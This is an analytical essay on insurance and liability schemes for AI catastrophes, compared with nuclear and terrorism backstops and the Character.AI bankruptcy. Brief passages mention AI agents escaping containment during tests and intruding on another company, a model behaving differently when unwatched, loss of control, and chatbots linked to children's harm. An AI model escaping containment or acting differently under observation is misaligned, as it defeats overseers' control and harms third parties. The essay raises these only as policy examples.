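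Insurers usually pass concentrated risks to reinsurers, which can combine Florida hurricanes with Japanese earthquakes. But a fault in a model used worldwide would cause losses everywhere at once, and CSIS compares the risk to terrorism or a pandemic. An insurer could protect itself by spreading its customers across models. If the 1,000 companies used ten models equally, and faults in different models were independent, the insurer would need $100 million instead of $1 billion. It could also offer a discount to companies that can switch to a second model when the first fails. Spreading customers across models would work less well in practice, because a few companies supply most of the leading models, and models trained on similar data may have the same faults.

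### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Harm short of a catastrophe can still leave a company owing more than it can pay. Character.AI runs a service where people chat with AI characters. Families sued it over harm to their children, and some said its chatbots had contributed to two children's suicides. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, agreed in principle to settle several of the suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings disclosed no terms and included no admission of liability.

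Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12. It had reached preliminary settlements with five families, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The settlements had not been finalized or paid, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that relies on Reuters.

The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of the bankruptcy. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue had never passed $5.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filings, legal costs contributed but the business was unsustainable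 even without them. The claims also made the company harder to sell. Its banker said they had put off bidders, and 28 potential buyers produced one unusable offer, according to *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026).

In a US bankruptcy, people who are suing the company generally have to stop their lawsuits and seek payment alongside its other creditors. Character.AI estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million and its assets in the same range, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It has since agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and a technology license to Disney for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A judge was due to consider the sales on December 7. They would raise $44.7 million, which is less than the low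 end of the company's estimated liabilities, so unless it has other money, some creditors will not be paid in full.

The families may not be able to turn to the new owner either. The contract the buyer signed in November requires a court finding that the buyer is not liable for users' earlier conversations (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against Google, which is much better able to pay.

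No insurer is publicly known to have paid any of the families, and news reports on the bankruptcy don't say what liability cover Character.AI had. A handful of claims like these would be small enough to insure. Compulsory minimum cover might have given the families money that other creditors could not claim. But an insurer might have refused to pay, as Meta's insurers did, because the company had deliberately designed its product that way.

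### How nuclear operators share the bill

Since 1957, the United States has had a scheme for nuclear accidents too large for any company to pay for. At that time, private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million. In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress promised another $500 million of public money for each accident and capped liability at the total of $560 million. The government later stopped providing this cover. A 1975 law required reactor operators to promise to contribute after an accident at any plant. By 1982, those promises came to about $400 million and private cover had grown to $160 million, which together matched the cap.

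Each large US nuclear site must now carry $500 million of private cover from American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all US reactors owe up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that amount. Congress has promised to look for further compensation but has not set any money aside.

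The act also simplifies claims. The insurance covers whoever is legally responsible, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator or a supplier was at fault. After an accident that the regulator classes as extraordinary, operators can't argue in their defense that they were careful.

Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the private layer, and operators have never had to contribute to the shared one. But the Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than $150 billion, about nine times the American limit. Critics call the limit a subsidy, since operators pay nothing for protection above it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor, but that figure depends heavily on how rare the worst accidents are.

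The insurers' engineers inspect the plants, and so does the industry. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other operators, and grades the plant on what the team finds. The operators' chief executives hear how one another's plants did. The grades also affect what an operator pays the industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves.

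The essayist aashishreddy suggests that operators set up INPO partly because one plant's negligence could cost all the others money. This was probably not the main reason, because in 1979 an operator would have owed at most $5 million per reactor after someone else's accident. It had much more to lose if the public turned against nuclear power or the regulator closed plants like its own.

Safety did improve greatly. In 1980 the typical US reactor shut down automatically about seven times per year of operation, and by the 2000s it did so less than once. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. It is hard to say how much insurance contributed, because federal regulation tightened at the same time. Every reactor is also in the same scheme, so there is no comparison like the one between Michigan and Illinois.

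Operators also had their own earnings to protect. The economist Catherine Hausman studied reactors that utilities had sold to companies whose earnings rose when the plants ran more. She found that safety got no worse after the sales and may have improved. A reactor with frequent faults is often shut down, so the measures that keep it running also make it safer.

The shared payments alone do little to make a careless operator more careful. After a $16 billion accident, the owner of the damaged reactor would owe the same $166 million per reactor as every other owner, about 1% of the total. The owner would also lose a plant worth billions of dollars. A developer whose model caused a disaster might still have the model, though it would lose customers and reputation.

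### Terrorism insurance and its subsidy

After insurers cut back terrorism cover in 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer business customers terrorism cover and has the government pay part of the largest losses, instead of making an industry share the cost.

| | US nuclear accidents | US terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The site's private insurers, up to $500 million | Each insurer, up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of cover |
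| Who pays next | All reactor operators, up to about $166 million per reactor | The government pays 80% and the insurer 20% |
| When the shared part starts | Losses exceed the private cover | The Treasury certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses pass $200 million |
| Limit | About $16 billion per accident | $100 billion a year |
| Who bears the shared cost in the end | The nuclear industry | Taxpayers, less what the Treasury recovers through a surcharge on policyholders |

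The act achieved Congress's main aim of getting insurers to sell the cover again, and roughly six in ten large companies buy it. But insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's share, and the later surcharge falls on careful and careless policyholders alike.

This weakens the incentive to prevent losses. Suppose a backstop on the same terms covered the hypothetical developer's $1 billion accident, and the developer's insurer had collected $1 billion in premiums the year before. The insurer would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the other $800 million, or $360 million. The $10 million safety measure would still prevent $15 million of expected harm a year, but it would reduce the insurer's expected claims by only $5.4 million. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the developer would not adopt the measure, because it would cost more than it saved them.

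A government can charge for guaranteeing insurers' losses. In Britain, the insurers' terrorism pool, Pool Re, pays the Treasury for its guarantee and has offered discounts to businesses that improve their security. A guarantee for AI losses could work the same way, but the government would have to price a risk that private insurers had declined to cover.

### Deciding what counts as an AI disaster

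A reactor stays in one place, and its operator needs a federal license and proof of cover. An AI model can run in any country, and some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. No US agency licenses the leading developers or could shut one down for failing to pay into a pool. It would also be harder to show what caused the harm. For example, aashishreddy says a court might not hold a developer responsible if its model contributed to a biological attack through several intermediate steps.

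Any scheme must also define the event that triggers payment. A vague definition can be expensive, as a dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers shows. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It damaged about 40,000 of Merck's computers, and Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Merck's property insurance covered damage to software and data, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts, and the US government had blamed the Russian military for the attack.

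A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. It held that the exclusion required some form of military action and did not apply to an attack on a drug company that had no part in the conflict. About $700 million was still in dispute by then. The two sides settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. Insurers had used similar wording for decades without adapting it to cyberattacks. In 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers to state in their cyber policies how they would treat government-backed attacks.

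AI losses could also be hard to classify. If a government's hackers use a commercial model to shut down hospitals, the loss might count as an AI failure, a cyberattack or an act of war. If a faulty update gives thousands of companies bad advice for three months, insurers could treat the claims as one event, which might trigger government cover, or as thousands of small ones, which would not. Letting an official decide doesn't remove the uncertainty. The Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 as terrorism under the act, and the nuclear regulator decided even Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary accident.

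### A pool in layers

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has a separate category for the worst losses, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, biological or nuclear harm, and loss of control over an AI system. It suggests that covering them may require a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop. Catastrophe bonds pay investors high interest, but the investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens.

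These could be layered so that no single payer would have to risk more than it could afford. After a $10 billion accident, for example, the developer might pay the first $100 million, ordinary insurers the next $400 million, the developers' mutual $3 billion, bondholders $500 million and the government the last $6 billion.

The developer and its ordinary insurer know the most about the developer's precautions, but they would have the least at stake, bearing only 5% of the loss between them. Some layers may also be hard to fill. The first tradable catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks, which insurers sold in late 2023, raised only about $400 million in total. Investors will want a definition that leaves no room for a dispute like Merck's, and an AI disaster could hurt their other investments at the same time.

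### Shared liability among developers

Weil suggests making every leading developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as nuclear operators must. Benjamin Gil Friedman made a similar proposal in 2025. Sharing the damages would make more money available to pay each judgment and give developers a reason to care about their rivals' precautions.

Suppose the hypothetical developer causes its $1 billion accident, pays its $100 million, and five richer rivals split the other $900 million, owing $180 million each. The $10 million safety measure would now save each rival an expected $2.7 million a year, or $13.5 million for all five, and would still save the developer $1.5 million. Together, the rivals would gain by paying for the measure or by forcing the developer to adopt it.

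That works only if they can see what the developer is doing and have some power over it. INPO's inspectors could see inside plants partly because most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete with one another and guard their methods. Competition law may also limit what they can agree to require of each other. There are also far fewer AI developers than reactors, so six developers would each have to pay about $2.7 billion to match the nuclear scheme. If a startup couldn't pay its share, the others would have to pay more.

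### A government backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI losses that the private market can't absorb, and to introduce it in stages. It mentions the nuclear and terrorism schemes as models, but they differ greatly in who pays. Under the terrorism model, taxpayers would cover most of a loss that AI companies had caused, and the companies' insurers would have less reason to prevent it.

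Trout points out that even without a formal backstop, companies may already expect a government rescue, and a government that helps them after a disaster will have collected no premium and imposed no conditions beforehand. With a formal backstop, the government could require inspections and charge companies for the protection. But if the price were too low, the backstop would subsidize risk-taking by developers, who would have good reason to lobby for a low price.

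### Punishing near misses

Weil has also argued that courts should award punitive damages when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe. If nobody could collect damages for the disaster itself, courts could charge the developer for the risk each time it led to a smaller incident. Suppose a developer's AI agents escape from a test and do $5 million of damage, and a court finds that one such escape in 200 would cause a $20 billion disaster. The court would add $100 million in punitive damages to the $5 million, so that over 200 escapes the developer would pay the full $20 billion.

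The award depends on the court's estimate of how likely an escape is to end in disaster. If only one escape in 2,000 would, the right amount is $10 million. American law would also limit the award. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual damages, and it doesn't let juries punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. In this example the award is 20 times the damages, and nearly all the people at risk are outside the lawsuit, so a legislature would probably have to create a new penalty.

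Punitive damages also require someone to sue. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face looks like the sort of incident Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face is not suing OpenAI. Large penalties would also discourage companies from reporting near misses to the confidential incident database that CSIS proposes. And California, where most of the leading US developers are based, doesn't let companies insure against punitive damages, so a developer's insurer would have no financial reason to help prevent these awards.

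### Whether ordinary precautions prevent disasters

Weil's case for insurance doesn't depend on any of these remedies, because he expects precautions that reduce insurable losses to make disasters less likely too. His examples are better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents. He cites the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence. It can show that the two benefits overlap but not by how much, so it helps to look at each precaution separately.

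| Precaution | Effect on ordinary insured claims | Effect on extreme harm |
|---|---|---|
| Containing agents during tests | Fewer break-ins at other companies | A dangerous model is less likely to escape |
| Checking for invented facts | Fewer claims over bad advice | Almost none |
| Making models refuse to help with biological weapons | Almost none | Possibly large |
| Testing whether a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching | Small | Possibly large |

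An insurer that pays only for ordinary claims has good reason to require the precautions in the first two rows but little reason to require the others. AIUC-1 fits this pattern because its rule on invented facts is much stricter than its rule on catastrophic misuse.

Heavy industry has more experience with the same question. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people. The panel that later investigated BP's refineries found that the company had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plants were safe, although that rate was a poor measure of explosion risk. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which BP was leasing, exploded and killed 11 people. Managers had come aboard that day partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

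Nuclear power is a better example for Weil, because a serious reactor accident often starts with an ordinary fault, and fewer unplanned shutdowns mean fewer chances for a fault to escalate. The overlap exists where a disaster would begin as a larger version of an everyday failure, but it is weak where the dangerous behavior causes no claims until the disaster itself, as when a model gives a terrorist accurate instructions.

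### Harm that no payment can deter

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount that claimants could collect. Weil cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A pool as large as the nuclear industry's would cover a thousandth of that. The leading AI companies are worth far more than such a pool, but most of that value is in their shares, whose price would probably collapse after a disaster the companies had caused.

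No payment scheme can therefore deter much of the harm from an engineered pandemic or a war that AI helped to start. The same is true of a loss of control so severe that no court was left to award damages, and of harm that investigators could never trace to a particular model. Larger funds would partly help with the pandemic but not with the others.

If the law barred developers from operating without cover, insurers could still stop a dangerous release by refusing to sell a policy. But an insurer that sold a $2 billion policy would pay out $2 billion whether the disaster did $10 billion of harm or $16 trillion, so it would have no financial reason to be stricter about the larger one. Weil would therefore keep these extreme risks under public oversight.
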